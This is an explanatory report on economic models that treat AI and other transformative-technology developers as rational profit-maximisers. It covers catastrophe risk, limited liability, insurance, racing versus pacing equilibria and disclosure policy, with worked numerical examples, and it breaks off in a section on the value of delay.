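# Assuming that developers of transformative technology are rational profit-maximisers: the case for it, its limits, and what it predicts about openness and secrecy

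## What the assumption says

A transformative technology is one that changes how most of an economy works, as steam power and electricity did and as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may. Economists sometimes use the term more narrowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply it only to a technology that every sector can use and that raises the growth rate of output as well as its level. Some transformative technologies may also cause a catastrophe, meaning a disaster that permanently ends the profits of every firm building them and may do far greater harm to everyone else.

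Forecasters and regulators therefore need some view of what a developer will do when the next step is profitable but might be catastrophic. A developer here is any organisation that builds the technology and decides how fast to go and what to reveal. Many economic models assume that each developer knows the risks, maximises its own expected discounted profit, and chooses the best response to whatever its rivals do. This report calls that the rational-developer assumption. Under it, a developer that takes a terrible gamble with other people's lives may have correctly calculated what is best for itself, because its calculation may leave out the harm to others.

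### Five claims in one

The assumption bundles together five claims, and any one of them can be false while the other four hold.

Under this assumption, a developer aims for profit and cares about safety, reputation or the public good only so far as these affect its profit. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call this "clearly an abstraction", since companies consist of people who care what their products do to the world. They still adopt it for much of their analysis as a kind of worst case.

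The developer also knows the probability of a disaster, though not when one will happen. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms advancing a dangerous technology, where the risk is a known function of how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Acemoglu and Lensman make the weaker assumption that firms do not know whether the technology is dangerous, but start with a correct estimate of the probability that it is and revise it properly over time. Actual firms may not meet even this weaker assumption, and Askell and colleagues point out that a company with inaccurate information about its own product will not invest in safety as much as its customers want.

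A further part of the assumption is that the developer chooses the best option available to it, which knowing the odds does not guarantee. A firm might understand that the next step is a bad bet and take it anyway because it has already spent ten billion dollars getting that far.

The assumption also treats a company as a single decision-maker. Real companies have boards, investors, executives and research staff who want and know different things. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch, and who expects to leave before any trouble starts, can rationally steer the company away from what is best for it. Askell and colleagues list poor corporate governance among the reasons that companies make bad decisions about risk.

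Finally, the developer knows that its rivals are like itself, knows that they know the same of it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality. Fudenberg and Koh relax this condition by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops developing. That suspicion may lead a firm to behave quite differently, even if it meets the other four conditions.

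The remedy depends on which claim fails. Better measurements of risk would help a developer that underestimates the hazard, but they would not change the behaviour of one that already estimates it correctly and would not suffer the harm.

### What the developer decides, and how it counts

A developer decides how fast to go, how much to spend on precautions, and how open to be. It can be open in four ways. It can release the design itself, which for an AI system mainly means the model weights, the numbers a trained system computes with. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the system. It can publish research findings, which help rivals build something similar without giving them the finished technology. It can publish safety research, meaning methods that make the technology less dangerous. And it can disclose the level of capability it has reached internally, without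 explaining how.

A firm can be open about one of these and secretive about another. For example, it could publish all its safety work but not disclose a system a year ahead of anything it sells. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) covers only the level of internal capability. In one version of its model, each firm's newest system stays hidden from its rival for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys it. Conclusions about that lag do not automatically apply to decisions about publishing weights.

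Under the assumption, a developer settles all such questions by comparing expected values. An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5.

The outcomes here stretch over years, so the developer also discounts future gains. At a discount rate of 5% a year, 100 due next year counts for about 95 today, and a firm that will earn 5 every year for ever is worth 100 today. "Profit" in these models always means the discounted sum of this year's gain and all later ones. Suppose a shortcut would bring the firm an extra 1 now but cost it 0.1 in every later year. At 5%, those later losses add up to 2, so a profit-maximising firm refuses the shortcut. At 20%, they add up to only 0.5, so it accepts. A profit-maximising developer is therefore short-sighted only if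 its discount rate is high.

Catastrophe enters through the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the disaster occurs given that it has not occurred yet. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a firm's payoff is its stream of profits, discounted and then weighted by the probability that the firm is still there to collect them:

$$V = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt-\Lambda_t}\,\pi_t\,dt$$

Here π is the profit at each moment, r the discount rate and Λ the hazard accumulated so far. A constant hazard has the same effect as raising the discount rate by that amount. The firm that earns 5 a year is worth 100 at a discount rate of 5%, but only 50 if it also faces a 5% yearly hazard.

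When there are several developers, the best choice for each depends on what the others do. Analysts then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. The same developers facing the same risks can have more than one equilibrium, and one may be much worse for every developer than another.

### A firm worth 100

Suppose a firm with no rivals is worth 100. It can take a step that raises its worth to 125 or, with probability p, causes a catastrophe that leaves it worth nothing. Staying put yields 100 for certain, and taking the step yields (1 − p) × 125 on average, so a firm that maximises expected profit takes the step if p is below 20%.

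Suppose society as a whole gains the same 25 if the step succeeds but loses 10,000 in a catastrophe. The step is then worth taking for society only if (1 − p) × 25 exceeds p × 10,000, which requires p to be below about 0.25%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Firm's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.9 | 15.0 |
| 1% | 23.8 | −75.3 |
| 10% | 12.5 | −977.5 |
| 25% | −6.3 | −2,481.3 |

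The firm will accept about eighty times as much risk as society should, yet it has made no error. It knows p, cares about its whole future, and turns down the step when the danger to itself is too great, as the last row shows. "Rational" here means that a firm's choices fit its own aims, so a rational firm can be very imprudent from everyone else's point of view.

The factor of eighty depends on the assumption that society's benefit equals the firm's 25. It may be much larger, because buyers of a new technology usually gain more than the price they pay. If society's benefit were 2,500, the firm and society would both accept a risk of up to 20%, and above 2,500 the firm would be too cautious. The result depends on the ratio of loss to gain. The firm stands to lose four times what it might win, so it takes too much risk when society stands to lose more than four times what society might win.

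*Racing to Ruin* contains a continuous version of the same calculation. A firm without rivals keeps developing as long as the proportional growth in its profit from further development exceeds the hazard rate. If the next stretch of development raises profit by 10% and carries a 6% risk of ruin, the firm continues; if the risk were 12%, it would stop. The rule does not include harm to outsiders. Rivals can make things worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, and Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, both derive conditions under which competing firms continue even though the expected value is negative for the firms themselves.

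### Why the firm's loss stops at 100

One could reply that the law makes people pay for the harm they do, so if a court could charge the firm the full 10,000, the firm would take that amount into account.

It would not, because it does not have 10,000. Lawyers call a party judgment proof when it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, since he loses everything either way. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility's expected penalty depends on its assets rather than on the full losses it could cause.

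A party that cares only about average outcomes should go ahead with a risky activity if the benefit exceeds the cost of taking care plus the probability of harm times the size of the harm. It will go ahead if the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the probability of harm times its own assets. As a result, parties take up activities they should avoid, and spend too little on care once they have started. Shavell shows that where the law makes injurers pay for all the harm they cause, those with assets below a certain level take no care, and above that level care increases with assets.

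This result does not always hold for people who dislike risk for its own sake. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, finds that some such people who could not pay damages in full spend more on care than some who could. The firm worth 100 does not dislike risk in this way, and neither do the firms in the models of Fudenberg and Koh or of Acemoglu and Lensman.

A catastrophe is a harsher case than any in accident law, because the disaster destroys the firm before a court can hold it liable. The firm worth 100 has already lost its 100, so making it liable for the full 10,000 afterwards would leave its threshold at 20%. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where disaster affects firms only by ending their profits. They add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms bore any part of society's losses.

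Any remedy must therefore affect the firm before the event. Under compulsory insurance, the firm would pay a premium in advance that reflects the whole expected harm. Cover for 10,000 at a 1% risk would cost about 100, four times what the step could earn, so the firm would drop the plan. It would never buy such a policy voluntarily. In Shavell's smaller example, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover $70,000 that the buyer would never have paid anyway. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory cover tends to improve care where insurers can observe how careful their clients are, but weakens the incentive to take care where they cannot. It may also be hard to find an insurer that could survive a true catastrophe and still pay the claim.

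Direct safety regulation also applies before harm occurs, and Shavell notes that its success depends on the regulator's ability to write the right rules. A firm that only has to follow the rules does not pay for the harm it causes while complying, so it may take up an activity it should have avoided.

The amount a firm can lose may also shrink over time. In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from developing the technology, so a firm that stops is safe. Fudenberg and Koh then consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. In that case, the firm stops only when the growth in its profit from further development is less than the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 5%, and another unit of development would raise profit by 8% and the yearly hazard by one percentage point. If the existing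 hazard is 5% a year, the threshold is 10% and the firm stops. If it is 15%, the threshold is 5% and the firm continues. A higher existing hazard makes a rational firm more willing to continue because it has less expected future profit to lose. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

### When nobody is sure of the damage

So far we have assumed that the firm knows p. A firm that is unsure whether its technology is dangerous has a reason of its own to wait and find out, which might narrow the gap. Acemoglu and Lensman test whether it does. Their "disaster" is milder than the catastrophe above. The technology turns out to have harmful uses, and the damage continues in the sectors that cannot switch back. Their examples include disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyber attacks.

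Each sector of the model economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would arrive at a random date, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to the new technology's capability. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mild evidence that it is not. In the illustrative calibration, people initially put the probability of disaster at 20% and expect it, if it comes, after twenty years on average. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, that probability falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and about 3% after forty.

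A private firm in a given sector, maximising expected discounted profit, adopts the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}-\frac{(\alpha-\gamma)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output the firm would get today, where Q is the quality of the new (N) and old (O) technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is what the firm puts at risk. It is the product of the belief in disaster μ, the rate λ at which a disaster would arrive, the probability η of being stuck, and the discounted loss from using a damaging technology for ever instead of the old one. The discount rate is ρ, and g is each technology's growth rate. The most important symbol is γ, the part of the damage that falls on the firm. A planner acting for society would apply the same rule but replace γ with δ, the whole of the damage. Since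 γ is at most δ, the firm never adopts later than society would want, and it adopts earlier whenever it bears only part of the damage.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration, the damage from a disaster ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Society should take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. As an illustration, they assume that a private firm bears the square root of the social damage, so if a disaster would cost four times the sector's output, the firm would bear twice the output. At the slower growth rate, that firm adopts in about year 29, when the believed probability of disaster is 5.5%. It would be better for society if the firm waited until about year 40, when that probability has fallen to a little over 3%.

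The firm has no profit motive to avoid damage that falls on others, but it still waits nearly three decades to adopt the technology, purely for its own profit. When the damage the decision-maker takes into account exceeds the technology's output, faster growth of the technology eventually slows adoption, for the private firm as well as for society. This is because a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and when its value is growing quickly, a short delay gives up little of the total.

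Firms do not necessarily start with the safest uses of a technology. In some sectors, a disaster may badly hurt society but hardly hurt the firm. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which is ruinous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Private firms adopt the technology early in such sectors, when they should adopt it there last. A single tax on all users can slow adoption everywhere but cannot reverse this order.

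The 40- and 60-year figures depend on parameters that Acemoglu and Lensman themselves stress are uncertain. Their model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same pace whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have, though they acknowledge that early adoption might speed up the learning or add to the risk. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends learning from early use instead of pausing, through many small experiments that would expose harms while the damage can still be contained. If people learn faster from trials than from waiting, the case for such a slow rollout is weaker. But a profit-maximising developer would probably run too few trials, since it would pay for each one itself while its rivals and the public shared in what it learned.

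## The case for making the assumption

Defenders of the assumption hold that it is useful even though it is false as a description of how companies think. The best-known version of this view is about how to judge any theory.

### Judging a theory by its predictions

In his 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics", the economist Milton Friedman argued that the only relevant test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience. A later book of the same title calls the essay the most cited and most controversial piece of methodological writing in twentieth-century economics. One of Friedman's examples was an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots well by supposing that he knows the physics, measures every angle by eye and solves the equations in an instant. He does none of this, but he would not be an expert unless he somehow arrived at the same shots. Friedman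 claimed that firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and customers and chose whatever brought the highest expected return.

He did not think any theory works everywhere. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum is accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof but very inaccurate for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. We can find out where the formula works only by testing it.

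Friedman's main evidence for profit maximisation was its long record in ordinary economic problems. The assumption has no comparable record for decisions about catastrophes. It does make predictions we can check long before any catastrophe, such as how a developer reacts when a rival catches up. Success in such tests would support the assumption but not establish it, because, as Friedman pointed out, evidence that fits one hypothesis always fits infinitely many others.

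The firm worth 100 from the previous section gains on average from its risky step if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. If we see it take the step, the chance could be 10% and the firm could know that, or the chance could be 30% and the firm could wrongly believe it is 10%. The "as if" theory predicts the firm's behaviour equally well in both cases, so a forecaster can ignore the difference. A regulator can't, because telling the firm the true figure would stop it only in the second case.

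### Firms that settle for good enough

Herbert Simon attacked the premise in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The textbook "economic man" must assign a value to every possible outcome, rank them all consistently, and know how likely each is to follow from each action. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

Simon proposed that people look for something satisfactory and then stop. Someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon applied the same idea to two middle-game chess positions, where he estimated that there were about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100. He called this kind of limited but sensible choice bounded rationality, a term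 that now covers a wide range of theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

A developer of this sort might decide what test result is safe enough, work until its system achieves it, and then go ahead without asking whether a slower plan was worth more. If the possible gain or the hazard changed, a rational developer would adjust its caution, but this one would carry on as before until a system failed the test.

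Defenders reply that stopping a search early can itself be optimal when searching is expensive. But to search for exactly the right length of time, a firm would have to estimate the cost and value of further information. Simon noted that people who follow his procedure don't have to estimate that cost.

A better answer, which Hodgson attributes to some economists, is that people often fail to maximise their payoffs but come close if the rewards are large enough and they have long enough to learn. Developers of a transformative technology are pursuing large rewards. They can learn how to set prices or hire engineers because they do these things repeatedly and soon see the results, but they cannot practise on catastrophes. If firms cannot learn to handle such risks, the remaining hope for the assumption is that markets will get rid of the firms that handle them badly.

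### What markets select

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how the assumption could work without anybody being rational. If thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations, an economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be later, although none of the travellers planned anything. Similarly, the firms that survive in a market are those that make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they do. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, credit Alchian with anticipating modern behavioural economics, because he granted that firms cannot really maximise profits and showed that economists could make useful predictions anyway.

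Alchian claimed less than many people who cite him. He argued that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, and these may be far below the maximum. He compared business to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. He also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who collect facts.

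Later economists tried to prove that selection favours profit-maximisers, with mixed results. Blume and Easley (2007) review these attempts in *Market Competition and Selection*. The argument works in a model by Nelson and Winter in which prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting what they earn. It fails in a model by Dutta and Radner, where earnings are uncertain. Owners who want the highest expected dividends leave only a limited amount of money in the firm, so a long enough run of bad luck eventually bankrupts it. The firms most likely to survive do not maximise expected profit.

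A shared catastrophe creates a further difficulty. If a bold firm growing 20% a year and a cautious firm growing 10% start at the same size and neither fails, the bold firm is about 2.4 times as large as the cautious one after ten years.

Suppose that a bold firm that survives for ten years becomes 2.4 times as large as a cautious firm that started at the same size. If boldness endangers only the firm taking the risk, and one bold firm in ten fails each year, about 35 of a hundred bold firms are left after ten years. Together they are smaller than a hundred cautious firms, so cautious firms make up more of the market. If the danger is instead a catastrophe that would end every firm at once, its yearly chance does not affect the firms' relative size, whether that chance is 1% or 15%. After ten years, either all the firms are gone or each bold firm is 2.4 times as large as a cautious one.

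Selection can even favour a firm that is harming its own prospects. Suppose growing at 20% a year gives the bold firm a 15% yearly chance of catastrophe, and slowing to 10% would remove the danger. Each year at full speed multiplies its expected size by 0.85 × 1.2, or 1.02, while slowing down would multiply it by 1.10. If profits grow in line with size, a profit-maximising firm would slow down. But the bold firm has about a 20% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and it would then have outgrown its cautious rival and appear to have chosen well.

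Alchian expected firms to imitate whatever successful rivals had in common, and to regard risk-takers who failed as "reckless violators of tried-and-true rules". Firms cannot learn caution this way from a catastrophe that ruins cautious and reckless firms alike, because no healthy cautious firm is left to compare with the failed risk-takers.

The defenders' best reply is that smaller accidents come first. If customers leave a firm after it causes an accident, markets may drive careless developers out of business before they can do anything worse. This would help if the habits that prevent small accidents also prevented the large one, but they may not. A company can be excellent at protecting customer data and hopeless at judging how dangerous its next product is. Selection gives us good reason to expect surviving developers to know how to make money in ordinary ways, but very little reason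 to expect them to weigh a shared catastrophe correctly.

### Losses and patient investors

In Alchian's account, firms that lose money do not survive. AI laboratories have made large losses but kept growing because investors covered those losses. This is compatible with profit maximisation, since a firm may accept years of losses if later profits outweigh them.

Suppose a laboratory will lose 10 a year for five years, then have an even chance of earning either 20 a year forever or nothing. At a discount rate of 10%, the losses cost 38 in today's money and the chance of later profits is worth 62, so the laboratory is worth 24. At a discount rate of 20%, it is worth about minus 10, so investors who discount the future that heavily would not fund it.

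Patient investors also have a lot to lose from a catastrophe. Added to the 10% discount rate, a yearly hazard of 5% reduces the laboratory's value to slightly below zero, while a firm that already earned a steady profit would lose only a third of its value. But the laboratory also has more to gain from hurrying. Reaching the profitable stage a year sooner would raise its value from 24 to 37. In exchange, it would accept a permanent extra hazard of up to about 1.7 percentage points a year, which adds up to a 16% chance of catastrophe over ten years.

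All this assumes that investors understand the hazard. Blume and Easley point out that well-informed investors would never fund a firm that fails to maximise profits, but investors with mistaken expectations might, and whether the firm survives then depends on whether those investors do. So the selection argument becomes a claim about investors, that those who are wrong lose their money in the market.

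If investors are equally patient and can trade a contract on every possible event, those with false beliefs sell their claims on events they think impossible, and in the long run only those with correct beliefs keep their wealth. This can fail when some contracts are missing. Optimists may push asset prices so high that better-informed people sensibly spend rather than save, and the optimists end up with most of the wealth.

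A market seems unlikely to supply the missing contract. An investor who expects a catastrophe can bet against the developers, but he loses money every year that it does not happen, and if it does happen there may be nobody left to pay him. Other investors may plan to sell their shares at the next funding round, so a laboratory that serves them will maximise the price the next buyer will pay, which may have little to do with its profits in twenty years.

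### One way to be right and many ways to be wrong

Many economists who accept these criticisms keep the assumption anyway, because they distrust the alternatives. If developers can be irrational, they might underestimate the risk, overestimate it, copy their rivals, or cling to an old plan out of pride. Some mistake could then explain anything a developer does, so the theory would not predict what developers will do. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon recalled that Friedman and other leading economists had been willing to leave the behavioural study of firms alone, provided it did not claim to be closely related to economics.

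The worry is reasonable, but assuming rationality alone constrains predictions less than one might think. Blume and Easley note that if we assume only that investors act sensibly on their beliefs, we can say little about asset prices. Similarly, an analyst who can choose what the firm worth 100 believes about the risk can explain why it took the step or why it refused. The predictions become definite only when the analyst also assumes that the firm knows the true risk, which is the hardest part of the assumption to defend for a technology without precedent.

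Even if firms have correct beliefs, more than one outcome may be possible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can either race (develop at full speed) or pace (limit their capabilities to what safety work can support). When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual pacing is not. When it is high, the reverse is true. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, so assuming that the firms are rational is not enough to predict which will occur.

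A defender can fairly say that two possible outcomes are better than an unlimited number. The discipline argument is also compatible with theories of error. An analyst can name one error in advance, find evidence for it elsewhere (psychologists and economists have plenty on how managers misjudge risk), and change only that part of the model.

### What happens when the rules change

Probably the most practical argument for modelling developers as rational is that it helps predict what they will do under a new law. The fact that they have published their model weights in the past is not enough to predict this, but knowing why they did so allows at least a reasonable guess.

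Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, apply the assumption to the European Union's AI Act, which lowers costs for open-source developers by exempting them from some of its requirements. In their model, a team that opens its system gains from outsiders' contributions but also helps its rivals, so it chooses openness if its own gain exceeds the boost to its strongest rival. If those amounts are 3 and 5, only an exemption worth more than 2 to the team would persuade it to open its system. An exemption would not change the decision of a team so far behind the leaders that it would have opened its system anyway.

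These teams want the largest possible lead over their best rival and do not care about profit as such. The policy argument therefore supports modelling developers' incentives, but it does not show that profit is the right incentive to model.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that secrecy makes abandoning pacing more tempting, because the longer a firm can hide its newest systems, the further ahead it can get before its rival reacts. Requiring firms to disclose their internal capabilities could therefore make mutual restraint easier to sustain, as well as informing the public.

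Such predictions can hold even if firms do not respond deliberately. Alchian imagines that wages rise and every employer insists that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that use a lot of labour still have higher costs and are more likely to fail, so the surviving firms use less labour on average. This process requires many firms and many failures, but only a handful of developers may be able to build the most advanced version of a technology.

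The policy argument is weakest when a rule's effect depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 1%, and at that risk the firm worth 100 gains about 24 on average by taking its step. A new law makes its wealthy parent company liable for 5,000 if there is a catastrophe. If the parent knows the true risk, it expects to pay 50 and cancels the project. If it believes the risk is 0.1%, it expects to pay 5 and carries on. A compulsory insurance premium of 50, set by an insurer who knows the true risk, would stop the project in both cases, because the parent must pay it whatever it believes.

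### If rational firms would race anyway

Assuming that developers are rational makes a model that predicts disaster harder to dismiss. If the disaster happens only because developers are foolish, one can always hope for wiser ones. That hope doesn't help if firms race even when they understand the danger perfectly. The firm worth 100, for example, took far too much risk without misjudging it.

Real firms may take less risk than rational ones would, because mistakes can slow a firm down as well as add to its risk. The rational case is therefore not a minimum. Suppose the true risk of the step is 10%, and a rational firm would take it. A firm that wrongly puts the risk at 25% will refuse. So will a firm that knows the risk but thinks the step would raise its worth from 100 to only 105, since it would then accept a risk of no more than about 5%. A slow committee or a failure to imagine what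 the technology could earn may protect the public better than a correct calculation would.

These errors do not necessarily cancel out across several developers, because the most optimistic one may be able to go ahead alone. That is a reason to study errors directly, but it does not show that the risk is at least as high as it would be if all developers were rational.

Rational firms also do not always race. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is not an equilibrium when the hazard is high, so two firms that race at full speed under those conditions must be departing from the assumption in some way. They may be underestimating the hazard, in which case convincing evidence of it would be enough to slow them down. When the hazard is low, the same evidence would change nothing, because the firms would race even if they believed it.

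## How fast and how carefully rational developers would go

Several models of rational developers racing towards a dangerous technology produce different results. In some, competition leads developers to drop almost every precaution, while in others they hold back voluntarily. Much depends on how the danger changes when one developer slows down and its rivals do not.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe, whatever precautions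 the losers took.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. They call e "enmity", but for a developer that cares only about profit, it is the fraction of the prize it misses out on when a rival wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the developer as a catastrophe, while if e is 0, the developer does not care who wins and has no reason to cut safety.

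Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the next by 0.3. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety level s and the enmity between teams is e, the second team expects a payoff of about s − 0.3 from overtaking and s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile when s is 0.3/e or less, so the leader sets s to 0.3/e. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. If the two teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

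Now suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if it wins. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

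When each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams cut more. For an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formulas give these chances of catastrophe:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

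Information raises the danger here because teams can see when they would gain by cutting safety. A team without it chooses one level of precaution to suit an average situation, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, takes fewer precautions.

Catastrophe is always least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since teams knew their resources but not how hard the task was. But once teams know their own capability, learning about their rivals' can make things safer. With two teams and both e and µ at one half, the chance of catastrophe is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both.

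Adding teams always raises the danger when teams know no one's capability, including their own, or know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the danger. For example, if e is one half and µ is 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of catastrophe from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut safety and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

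A higher µ and lower enmity also make every version safer. With a higher µ, capabilities can differ more widely, so cutting safety, which adds at most 1 to a score, seldom changes the winner. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the danger for the two fully informed teams in the table from 42% to 23%.

The teams choose once and cannot react to each other, and safety does not improve while they wait. So we cannot use the model to determine whether rivals who watch each other over time could agree, even tacitly, to slow down.

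### Racing, pacing, or either

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can observe and react to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Above it, both firms face a common hazard, which may grow as the leader pulls further ahead of safety. The firms race when the hazard is low, pace when it is high, and may do either in between.

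A firm's profit at each moment is

$$e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$$

where A_i is its own capability and A_j its rival's. The rate α measures how fast its profit grows with its own capability, and β how fast its rival's progress erodes it. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit from advancing together. We can take α as 2, β as 1 and g as one half. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at a rate of 1. If both pace, keeping level with safety, it grows at half that rate.

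Because the hazard can change along the way, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard under which racing from the safety threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, joint racing is therefore worth more to each firm than joint pacing. Either firm can secure at least the joint racing payoff by racing on its own, so joint pacing cannot last.

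If its rival will race regardless, a firm that slows from full speed to g gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example. This is more than the 0.5 it would give up if both slowed, because the rival's progress keeps eroding its profit at the full rate. A leading firm gains from pacing for a while against such a rival only if the effective hazard exceeds 1, and in that case not every firm races.

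When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3 (these are rates per unit of the model's time, not per year). For each unit of initial profit, firms that start level at the safety threshold each get 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, if both pace for ever, and 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345, if both race for ever, so both prefer the pacing equilibrium.

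A firm cannot get the better outcome just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader with a small advantage that paces while its rival keeps racing. The danger disappears until the rival catches up, and then the race resumes. The leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. If the two firms were level, slowing down would not provide even a short period of safety, because the rival would keep advancing the frontier at full speed.

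Slowing down is profitable only if the rival slows down in response. One way firms can bring this about is for each to go slowly as long as the other always has, and to threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. This works if going slowly is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard is low enough for the threat to be believable. Each firm must also notice quickly when the other speeds up, so hidden capabilities make the threat less effective.

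Safety progress changes all these results. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.75 whenever the frontier is beyond safety. The effective hazard is then also 0.75.

| Speed of safety (g) | Cutoffs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 1.8 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing |

When safety advances almost as fast as firms can, they lose little by pacing themselves to it. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, because a patient firm gives more weight to dangers later in the race.

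These regimes describe only two patterns of behaviour, and the firms may have other equilibria. Below the lower cutoff, for instance, Fudenberg and Koh prove that level firms must race only if they also discount the future heavily enough. Starting conditions also matter. Firms already far ahead of safety would lose so much growth and face so much danger while waiting for it to catch up that they keep racing even under the pacing strategy. Rational restraint may therefore be possible only early in a race.

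### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the same conflict in months and percentages. In the model, three AI laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use to make systems more capable. They race through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time to accumulate, so each new level of capability is less dangerous when the laboratories reach it.

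Gan defines the value of a month, V, as how much one more month of delay reduces the accumulated hazard. With N laboratories, we can find the point where a racing laboratory stops slowing down by working out what it would gain or lose by arriving a month earlier.

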